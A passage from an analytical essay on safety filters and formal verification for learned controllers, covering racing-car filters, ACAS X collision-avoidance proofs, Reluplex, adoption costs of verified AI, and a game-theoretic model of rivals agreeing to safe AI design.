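Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested the filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead and solved its optimisation problem 80 times a second. In one test, a person with a joystick deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the wall, but the filter kept the car on the track.

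In the other test, a neural network learned to imitate an MPC racing controller while driving the real car. At first the network's steering would have cut corners, and the filter had to correct it repeatedly. After a few rounds of training, the filter made almost no large corrections. The filter therefore made it possible to train an unverified controller on a real car without crashing it. The MPC controller being imitated could run offline, which let it plan further ahead than MPC can in real time. A network may therefore learn to drive better than the MPC controller that could run on the car.

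The guarantee was incomplete. Tearle and colleagues made the track limits soft so that the solver would always have an answer. Their set of safe states was valid on stretches of constant curvature but not where two stretches meet. They checked the set by searching for violations from 1,000 random starting points and found none, which is good evidence but does not prove that none exist.

They did not publish lap times with and without the filter, so their experiment does not show how much it slowed the vehicle. Other racing tests suggest that the slowdown can be small. In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a simpler filter, which checks only that the next action does not move the vehicle toward an unsafe region too quickly, raised the average time from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds, or 0.5%. Collisions fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per run, but the test covered only five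 laps.

The filter's design matters a great deal. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared filters in 1,000 simulated races each. Two kept the car safe in about 98% of races, but average two-lap times were 111.4 seconds with one and 97.4 with the other. The slower filter only avoided danger and tended to leave the car stuck behind a slower opponent, while the faster one also accounted for overtaking and staying ahead. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a filter that accounted for how much it would have to intervene later halved the average correction over 100 collision-avoidance tests.

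A filter with extra requirements can also reject most of what the learned controller proposes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) tested learned controllers that broke their limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes. Adding a filter eliminated violations in the standard tests. To guarantee that the machine would reach its target, the filter also required each new plan to reduce the optimisation objective by a set amount. A strict version of this rule accepted only 4.4% of proposals for a robot arm. A looser version accepted 97.1% and kept the guarantee, provided the model was exact.

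The best evidence on a full-size car comes from Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They trained a neural network to estimate the smallest distance the car would keep from the edge of the track if it drove as well as possible under the worst disturbances. The filter tries 129 possible commands and picks the one closest to the driver's that keeps this estimated distance large enough. A professional driver told to leave the track did not manage to in any session, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time.

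In simulation, Sahin and colleagues also measured how much a filter slows the car when it allows for uncertainty about grip. Allowing for grip up to 10% above or below the estimate reduced average speed by up to 8.5% on familiar courses, though at several levels of grip it made almost no difference. The unfiltered controller went off the track in every trial because the researchers had deliberately tuned it badly, so the tests do not show how much the filter would slow a well-tuned controller.

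### Proving the controller safe in advance

The alternative is to prove before deployment that the neural network itself behaves safely. Researchers usually do this with a barrier certificate, described above, or a Lyapunov certificate, which shows that the system settles at a target. A Lyapunov certificate is a function V of the state x that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step under the controller π:

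V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x except the target

If a controller halves a ball's distance from its target at each step, the square of the distance is a Lyapunov certificate, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value. Like a barrier certificate, a Lyapunov certificate can be a second neural network, which a verifier checks over a whole region of states.

Verification gets harder very quickly as the number of state variables grows. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten intervals, it has 1,000 boxes to check for three variables, 100,000 for five and 10 trillion for thirteen. Good verifiers can rule out many boxes at once, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the computation required still grows rapidly and that large networked systems remain an open problem. According to *Learning Certified Neural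 Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact methods are also hard to apply to deeper networks.

Recent proofs cover small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verified a controller that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with random disturbances and was able to certify systems with up to five variables, where an earlier method had failed from three upwards. The race cars and drones are larger, but the evidence for their safety is weaker:

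| System | State variables | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Floating iron ball | 3 | Formal proof about the neural controller |
| Test systems with random disturbances | Up to 5 | Formal certificate |
| Miniature race car | 6 | Predictive filter, with a partial proof and tests |
| Full-size car | 8 | Learned filter, with tests only |
| Racing drone in a tunnel | 13 | Proof for hard limits, but flown with soft ones |

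A system made of many similar parts may be easier to verify. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each vehicle or robot a certificate that depends on its neighbours, then reuse the controllers and certificates in other groups with the same structure. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) seeks to prove that a disturbance, such as sudden braking, does not grow as it passes along a line of vehicles.

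### How much is left for verifying the AI

If a filter can guarantee safety around any controller, verifying the neural network is worth no more than the cost of the filter, including the performance lost when it intervenes and the computing and engineering it needs. In the invented plant example, the unverified learned controller had a running cost of 92, while the verified one had a total cost of 93.4. Using the unverified controller with a filter that prevented all the accidents would therefore be cheaper than using the verified one if the filter cost less than 1.4 a year.

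Dalrymple's gatekeeper would also let an AI system act only within agreed limits, so widespread use of safety filters would be a success for guaranteed-safe AI in the broad sense, even if nobody verified the neural networks whose actions they check.

Supporters of verifying the AI itself can reply that a filter needs an accurate model, a known safe backup and fast computation, and that large systems may lack all three. They are right about the need for an accurate model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor model errors can make a filter fail, and they add a way for it to recover. In simulations by Sahin and colleagues, the car stayed on the track when the filter's estimate of grip was off by 0.10. When the true grip was 0.92 and the estimate was off by 0.20 in either direction, the car left the track in at least 40% of trials. But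 the same error could also make a proof about a neural controller worthless.

The need for a backup is also a serious obstacle. A car can slow down and follow the centre line, but a national grid cannot stop. Its backup would need a set of states in which a simple controller could keep the whole grid safe indefinitely, and finding that set is itself a certificate problem. Engineers who cannot solve it for a simple controller probably cannot solve it for a neural network. If they did verify a neural controller, they could use it as the backup and let a better, unverified controller run the grid most of the time.

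Advance verification has a clearer advantage in computation, because a verified controller needs no solver while it runs. This matters little for a cooling system that acts every five minutes, but it could matter a great deal for SAGEflex's thousand household devices, which do not communicate, because a central filter would need every device's planned action. Reusing certificates, as Zhou, Wu and Yang do, might help with so many similar devices. However, devices on a local grid can affect the voltage of many others, not just a few neighbours, so the method may not transfer easily.

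Verifying the filter itself may also be useful. On the full-size car, the filter relied on an unverified neural network because exact methods could not handle the problem. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), which also used a full-size car, evaluated its learned filters against a larger neural network for the same reason. A proof about such a filter would protect against mistakes by any driver or AI system, so it could be more useful than a proof about one controller. But the network that Sahin and colleagues used takes more than 1,000 inputs, most of them describing the track ahead, whereas the formally certified systems in the table have at most five state variables.

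## Aircraft collision avoidance: separating the optimisation from the proof

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell a pilot or a drone how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers optimised it first, and other researchers applied formal methods to it afterwards, so the benefits of the two steps are easier to separate than in most of the cases above. Researchers have built neural networks for ACAS X with only five inputs and 300 neurons each, which is small enough for exact proofs.

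The airliner version would replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS works. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it models a climb and a descent and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation. Engineers added many rules to cope with sensor errors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. These rules are hard to change. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

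### Computing the table of advice

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table. Each entry gives the expected cost of one advisory in one state. The airliner version uses only vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb". The state consists of the height difference, both vertical speeds, the horizontal distance, the speed and direction of the relative motion, and the previous advisory.

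The designers put a large cost on a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They put small costs on alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory and reversing it. They also model how likely each aircraft is to change course and how quickly the pilot will respond. Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

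Q(s, a) = cost of advisory a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = lowest Q(s, a) over all advisories

P is the probability that state s′ comes next. Q is the same kind of quantity that reinforcement learning estimated by trial and error for the water tank, but here a program calculates it directly from the model.

For an invented example, suppose height comes in blocks of 100 feet. A near-collision costs 1,000, and it happens if both aircraft end up in the same block. Each step with an alert costs 60. Without an alert, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and moves up or down one block with probability 0.2 each. After a "climb" advisory, it moves up one block with probability 0.8, two with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.1. "Descend" is the mirror image. One step before the closest approach, the expected costs are:

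| Height relative to the other aircraft | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 600 | 160 | 160 |
| One block above | 200 | 60 | 860 |
| Two blocks above | 0 | 60 | 160 |

The entry for "climb" when level is 60 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 160. The lowest costs in the three rows are 160, 60 and 0, and the program uses them to fill in the previous step. For an aircraft that is level with the other one two steps before the closest approach, the entries are:

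no alert: 0.6 × 160 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 120

climb: 60 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 160 = 124

It is slightly better to wait and see whether the aircraft drifts up or down. If it is already one block above, the penalty is 66 for climbing and 68 for waiting, so the alert should come at once. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same kind of delay in their optimised logic, and it surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

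The version described needed up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer filled in the table in about 10 minutes. In flight, the software estimates the state once a second and looks up the best advisory.

### What optimisation achieved

Holland and colleagues measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They simulated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They tested TCAS and ACAS X on the same flight paths, with the same models of sensor error and pilot response. The risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also caused half as many near-collisions as TCAS did.

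The alert counts come from replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy airports. More than 80% of the TCAS alerts in these records came during normal operations, often when two aircraft were passing safely, 500 feet apart vertically. ACAS X gave 50% fewer alerts overall (59% in the paper's summary) and 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that tell a pilot to climb or descend. This comparison probably favours ACAS X, because the records cover encounters in which TCAS had alerted and so leave out any in which only ACAS X would have.

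These gains required no machine learning or formal proof, but they required a lot of human judgement. The team revised the logic nine times in fifteen months. The first three versions gave more disruptive alerts than TCAS, so the designers increased the penalty for advisories that demand a large change in vertical speed. The quality of the optimum also depends on the quality of the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a version that gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, which the model did not include.

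### Proving that an advisory is safe

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues wanted to know when the table's advice is certain to prevent a near-collision. The table was too big to model directly, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory and compared the table with those regions. The fullest account is *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

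Suppose an aircraft is flying level and receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The weakest response that the model allows is an upward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8.05 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that speed. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

25t − 25² / (2 × 8.05) feet

If another aircraft in level flight will come within 500 feet horizontally in 20 seconds, the climbing aircraft will have gained at least 461 feet by then. The advisory is therefore safe if the other aircraft is less than 361 feet above. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the limit falls to 236 feet. The full calculation covers every advisory and starting speed, and includes cases where the pilot accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

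The researchers modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near-collision can happen as long as every advisory is inside its safe region. The proof assumes that the other aircraft never turns or changes its vertical speed, that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, that the software has the exact positions of both aircraft, and that the pilot follows the advisories.

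Once the safe regions are known, checking an entry takes only arithmetic. Checking the table's 648 billion stored states took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region but another advisory would have been inside.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all states, when the pilot takes three seconds to respond. That percentage may be too low. The 2016 paper found a similar number but ran this check only on the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory already in force, and 15 billion is nearly 8% of those.

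Most counterexamples are not dangerous. ACAS X often delays its advice, or gives mild advice that it can strengthen later, to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. Jeannin and colleagues therefore verified a second set of regions, in which a later advisory can still correct the first. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of the stored states. Some of these may also be harmless, because the regions are stricter than necessary.

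In one of the 2015 counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. Another is 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same speed, and the two will reach the same horizontal position in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will pass about 1,000 feet above the second. The table's advisory to the first aircraft is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys and there is no later correction, the first aircraft levels off after gaining 155 feet and the other descends to within 67 feet of its height, so the advisory causes a near-collision.

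Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began to improve that estimate as a result. But the 2016 paper describes a very similar case, again involving "do not climb", that the ACAS X team had also found by simulation.

The comparison does not prove that ACAS X is safe, even under the stated assumptions. Between stored states, the software blends the scores of the neighbouring states and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of them. It also adjusts the scores in flight, for instance near the ground. The researchers checked neither step and call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. Later work relaxed some of the assumptions about motion. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which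 the other aircraft can also make decisions.

### Compressing the drone table into neural networks

The drone version, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. Its table for this advice has 120 million states with five scores each. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned out the original by a factor of 180, while existing certified aircraft computers could handle only about 120 megabytes. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying that hardware would be slow and expensive.

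Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Training gave extra weight to errors that could change which advisory scored best. The network took up only 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower than the table. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, each for one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network runs for each state, so this method is about as fast as using the table.

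The final networks were about a thousand times smaller than the table but hardly any safer. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0145% with the networks and 0.0147% with the table, a difference of about 21 near-collisions that could easily be chance. The networks alerted slightly less often but reversed their advice more often, in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%. An earlier set of small networks had a near-collision rate 25% higher than the table's, and changing the training data fixed this.

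It also made the advice harder to check. The drone table uses the nearest stored state, so when the position is known exactly, a program can list every advisory the table could produce. Testing cannot do the same for a neural network, so part of the value of a proof about these networks is to restore a certainty the table already provided.

### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier and tested it on the 45 networks. Each neuron outputs max(0, x), much like those in the small dispatch network described above, so it has two cases, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It starts with values that may break some of the neurons' rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. In a preliminary test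 on eight simple problems, Gurobi solved three within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

In the main test, Reluplex searched for inputs that would break any of ten properties. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in both versions | 11 hours |
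| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

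Over all ten properties, Reluplex gave 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five cases. Thirty-five of the counterexamples came from one property, which was too strict because the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

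Each of these properties describes a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how both aircraft move, so none of the properties guarantees that two aircraft will not collide. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the safe regions of Jeannin's team to address this. They also warn that Reluplex's answers are not strictly guaranteed, because of rounding errors in its arithmetic.

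Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual contest that compares verifiers on standard hardware. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that tools proved six ACAS Xu properties in 1 to 28 seconds each, though it records no time for one tool on one property. Reluplex had averaged 5 minutes to 2.7 hours per network on the properties it proved for 41 or 42 networks.

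Some of the improvement comes from hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams could use 64 processor cores or a graphics processor. Teams earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Verifiers can evidently make mistakes, so a fast answer still needs a separate proof checker before anyone relies on it.

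### What the proofs were worth

Finding errors is the best-documented benefit of formal methods, but the published counts are a poor measure of its value. A single fault, such as a poor timing estimate, can produce a huge number of counterexamples. Simulation also found some of these faults, so only those it would have missed or found too late count as added value. Jeannin and colleagues say that some of their counterexamples led to design improvements, and they turned others into test cases for the developers. They did not measure how much the improvements reduced collision risk.

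Regulators' confidence is harder to assess. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work by Jeannin's team, presumably because it expected the results to be useful. FAA slides from 2022 or later list a standard for the airliner version, effective February 2020, but no equipment certified under it and no applications. The European regulator, EASA, has proposed allowing airliners to carry either TCAS or ACAS X. None of this shows how much the proof contributed to either regulator's decisions.

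Confidence from a proof could matter more for the drone networks, because Julian and colleagues describe neural networks in certified, safety-critical aircraft systems as unprecedented. If a regulator accepted the networks only with a proof, the best permitted alternative would be a computer with enough memory for the original table. The networks and proof together are therefore worth at most the extra cost of that computer, since they provide almost the same safety as the table.

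Nobody on these projects measured whether the proofs changed performance. Jeannin and colleagues propose three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X: penalise unsafe advisories during optimisation, add a penalty in flight, or put a safety filter on the final advisory. All three could prevent some near-collisions but also bring back unnecessary alerts. Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are cases where ACAS X waits by design, so a filter that enforced the stricter regions would restore some of the alerts that optimisation removed.

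A rough calculation can compare the possible benefits of optimisation and formal methods. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours. If the 59% reduction in simulated risk carried over to real collisions, optimisation would prevent 0.59 of a collision in that time. If fixing the errors found by formal methods removed 10% of the remaining risk, and simulation would have missed all of those errors, formal methods would prevent a further 0.04. At an assumed $2 billion per collision, optimisation would be worth about $1.2 billion per 100 million flight hours and formal methods about $80 million.

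The 10% is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero. But the formal work could be worthwhile even if the figure were much lower than 10%. Eight days on the cluster would cost less than $5,000, assuming 5 cents per core-hour. The specialists' time must have cost far more, but they can reuse the safe regions for later versions of the table because the proof does not depend on the table's contents.

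## How large the incentive to adopt is

An operator has a reason to adopt verified AI only if it beats the best alternative that the operator may use. Let R₀ be the yearly running cost of that alternative and R₁ the running cost of the verified controller. Let p₀ and p₁ be their yearly probabilities of a serious accident, L the loss from one accident, and K the yearly cost of the model, the proof and their upkeep. Verified AI is worth adopting if

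(R₀ − R₁) + (p₀ − p₁) × L > K

The left side is the added value before assurance costs. When the alternative is a learned controller without a proof, (p₀ − p₁) × L is the safety part of the guarantee's value.

In the invented plant example, suppose each unit is £1 million a year and the unverified controller's accident loss of 1.5 comes from a 1% annual chance of a £150 million accident. The verified controller costs £1 million a year more to run but prevents £1.5 million of expected losses, so the left side is £0.5 million. Subtracting K, which is £0.4 million, leaves the operator with a gain of £0.1 million a year.

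### What a model and a proof might cost

Two sets of ARIA grants give a rough idea of K. The first-phase application teams in the programme Dalrymple founded received £5.4 million, or about £540,000 each. The programme is also spending £22 million, or £2.75 million each, on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are correct. Together, one grant of each size comes to about £3.3 million. Spread over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%, that is about £0.4 million a year, the same as in the plant example.

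The two figures match by coincidence. Research grants are not prices, the teams that drafted models also interviewed users and planned evaluations, and neither figure includes later revisions of the model and the proof. The true K for a large plant could easily be several times higher or lower.

A company that sells controllers can spread K, the cost of a proof, across customers with similar sites. The learned controller in the Chinese server room saved $6,500 a year. Even if a proof deserved credit for that whole saving, about 60 such rooms would have to share a proof costing $400,000 a year for it to break even.

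The customers would also have to accept a proof that someone else produced. Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis for Dalrymple's former programme treats this as an open problem. A regulator needs good reason to think that a proof is about the system in question, and a vendor may want to let others check the proof without revealing confidential details.

### When the model is wrong

A proof can't protect against an error in its own model or specification. Let e be the probability of such an error, q the yearly probability of an accident if there is one, and b the accident probability that the proof allows when the model is right. Then

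p₁ = (1 − e) × b + e × q

One specification in Dalrymple's original thesis requires the probability of harm to stay below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a proof establishes that bound for a year of operation, but the model it relies on has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong model brings a 10% chance of harm. The real probability of harm is then 0.21%, about 21 times the certified limit. A proof ten times as strict would lower it only to 0.20%. Once model error accounts for most of the risk, the operator should spend money on a better model instead of a tighter proof.

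The plant example assumed that the verified controller had no accidents. The next table keeps b at zero and q at 10% but allows the model to be wrong. It also assumes that the unverified controller is just as vulnerable when the plant behaves in ways the model left out. Amounts are in millions of pounds a year.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Safety value of the proof | Total cost of verified AI | Added value if unverified learning is legal | Added value if it is banned |
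|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 93.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 93.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4% | 0.9 | 94.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 94.9 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Verified AI is worth adopting only if the chance of a wrong model is below about 0.7% where unverified learning is legal, or below 4% where it is banned. If that chance is 10%, all of the unverified controller's accident risk comes from things outside the model, so verification prevents no accidents.

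An operator can only guess at e, but such errors are not unusual. The standard paper on unit commitment contained a wrong constraint, and in Luo and colleagues' trials, one chiller's temperature reading differed by 2 °F from that of the sensor in the supply pipe.

Dalrymple proposes monitoring the model continuously, which would lower q. If the monitoring gave operators enough warning to prevent half of the accidents that a wrong model would cause, the verified controller's total at e = 2% would fall from £93.7 million to £93.55 million, before the cost of the monitoring. The unverified controller, at £93.5 million, would still be slightly cheaper.

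Using the proof to justify a smaller safety margin raises expected accident losses, because the margin also protected the plant against errors in the model. If a smaller margin doubled q to 20%, these losses would rise by £0.3 million a year at e = 2%. The operator would gain overall only if the smaller margin saved more than that.

### What a ban on unverified controllers changes

A ban on unverified controllers raises the incentive to adopt verified AI by removing an alternative. At e = 2%, the operator in the example would choose the unverified controller if it were legal, at a cost of £93.5 million. Under a ban, the best alternative is MPC at £94 million, so the operator adopts verified AI at £93.7 million. The ban raises the added value of verified AI by £0.5 million but leaves the operator £0.2 million worse off.

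Such a ban can still make sense if other people bear part of the loss. A blackout, for example, costs a grid's customers far more than it costs the grid company. Suppose an accident at the plant also does £100 million of damage to neighbours, who get no compensation. Counting that damage, the unverified controller costs £94.5 million a year and the verified one £93.9 million, so the ban saves society £0.6 million a year. Making the operator pay for the damage would have the same effect without a ban, provided it could afford to pay after an accident. But if MPC poses no risk to the neighbours, verified AI would save only £0.1 million a year compared with MPC.

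A law that allowed learned controllers only with a formal proof would raise the incentive to adopt verified ones. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require such a proof. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, and developers then have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

Requirements like these make every learned controller more expensive, verified or not, and may not apply to a conventional scheduler. They give verified AI an advantage over unverified AI only if a proof makes compliance easier, and they may give MPC an advantage over both.

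*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a strategic model in which one company creates general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular field. In this model, weak safety rules that applied only to the specialist could make the final product less safe. Dalrymple's workflow has the same division of labour, since it adapts frontier models to run a grid or a supply chain, so a weak rule for grid operators alone might have a similar effect.

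### The game between rivals

In his thesis, Dalrymple also argues that rival countries or companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until they had built good enough defences against rogue AI. He argues that cooperation could be rational if building those defences took less than 15 years and the safe systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would.

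The argument rests on a game with two players, each of whom chooses "safe design" or "mainstream" AI. Its main quantities are:

- T, the number of years for which the players restrict themselves to safe design.
- α₀, the fraction of unconstrained AI's value that safe design still earns during those years. (The thesis at one point describes returns as "a factor of α0 less", but its formula uses α₀ as the fraction kept.)
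- γ, the value today of £1 received in a year's time. Dalrymple takes it from the US federal funds interest rate of 5.33%, so γ = 1/1.0533, or about 0.95.

If unconstrained AI would earn the same amount every year forever, the years after T account for γᵀ of its total present value, and the years before T for the remaining 1 − γᵀ. Safe design earns the fraction α₀ before T and everything afterwards, so its overall share is

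α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

This agrees with the integral in the thesis. In Dalrymple's example, T is 10 and α₀ is 16.9%. Then γ¹⁰ is 0.595, and α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.66, as he reports.

The other assumptions turn α into payoffs. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, losing it to a mainstream rival who has no accident is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone. Accidents have a probability of 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. If the winner uses safe design, the loser gets 99% as much as the winner. One player's expected payoffs are then:

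| Own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.51, for example, is the 95% chance of winning times the 50% chance of avoiding an accident, or 0.475. The other 0.03 comes from the small chance that the safe rival wins and shares the benefits.

If the rival chooses safe design, a player gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. Mutual safe design is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, a player gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing safe design, so both choosing mainstream AI is also an equilibrium. The game, a type known as a stag hunt, does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

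### Delay matters more than payoff

With these assumptions, mutual safe design is an equilibrium whenever α is at least about 50.5%. The formula gives α for other delays and payoffs:

| | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α if α₀ = 0 | 59% | 46% | 35% |
| α if α₀ = 5% | 62% | 49% | 39% |
| α if α₀ = 16.9% | 66% | 55% | 46% |
| Smallest α₀ that makes cooperation rational | 0 | 9% | 23% |

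With a ten-year delay, cooperation is rational even if safe design earns nothing in the meantime, and this holds for delays of up to about 13 years. An α₀ of 5% extends the limit to just over 14 years, so the 5% condition matters only for delays between those two limits. With a 20-year delay, even the thesis's 16.9% is too low to make cooperation rational.

Around T = 10, shortening the delay by one year raises α by about 3 percentage points. To have the same effect, α₀ would have to rise by about 7 percentage points.

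The thesis's own figures show the same thing. According to Dalrymple's chart, people currently expect a delay of 30 years and an α₀ of 3%, and a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. By the formula, α would rise from 23% to 54%. The shorter delay alone would raise it to 52%, but the higher α₀ alone to only 26%.

If the game is accurate, savings on power grids do little to make cooperation rational, and ARIA would do more by speeding up work on defences. Verified software for cybersecurity might do that, although ARIA gave other reasons for changing course.

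The payoff still affects how much the players need to trust each other. With a ten-year delay and an α₀ of zero, a player should choose safe design only if the rival is at least 70% likely to do the same. When α₀ is 16.9%, that threshold falls to 57%. An early payoff could therefore help bring about cooperation that was already rational.

The discount rate is one of two other inputs that matter at least as much as α₀. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year would need an α₀ of about 20% with a ten-year delay. A government that used 1%, a rate the thesis also considers, could wait more than 60 years without any payoff.

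The other factor is the chance that mainstream AI causes an accident. The α needed for cooperation is almost exactly one minus that chance. Dalrymple chooses 50% as a "minimally confident" estimate of the risk, but someone who put it at 20% would require an α of 81%. With a ten-year delay and Dalrymple's interest rate, safe design would then have to earn 53% of unconstrained AI's value. Rivals who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether to cooperate, and better control of power stations is unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

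### Whether conventional savings count

α₀ is a share of unconstrained AI's value, so it should leave out savings that MPC and MIP could provide without AI. Suppose that, in some group of industries, unconstrained AI would save £100 million a year, verified AI £20 million, and conventional software alone £16 million. The simple ratio of 20 to 100 makes α₀ 20%. But the players can have the £16 million whichever strategy they choose. AI adds £84 million without restrictions and £4 million with them, so α₀ is 4.8%, just below Dalrymple's 5%.

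The effect of conventional savings on the game depends on what an accident destroys. If an accident destroys only the gains from AI, conventional savings add the same amount to all four payoffs and so can't change anyone's choice.

If an accident would also destroy the conventional savings, both players have more to lose. If those savings are worth a tenth as much as unconstrained AI, the α needed for cooperation falls from 50.5% to about 45.5%, and the players could wait 15 years without any payoff from AI instead of 13. This effect comes from the danger of an accident, so it would be the same even if verified AI never improved on MPC.

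The same reasoning applies to everything else an accident might destroy. If the existing economy is worth as much to the players as the gains from unconstrained AI, and an accident would destroy both, the required α falls below 1%. In the thesis, accidents can be as serious as human extinction, but α₀ is measured against AI's profits. A consistent version would either count the whole economy as at stake, which makes the early payoff almost irrelevant, or count only AI's profits, which excludes the savings from MPC.

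If unconstrained AI added 10% to Britain's economy of roughly £3 trillion, even 5% of that gain would be £15 billion a year. Reaching that total would take 75 domains worth £200 million each, or more if conventional software could supply part of the value.

### Baselines that AI is improving

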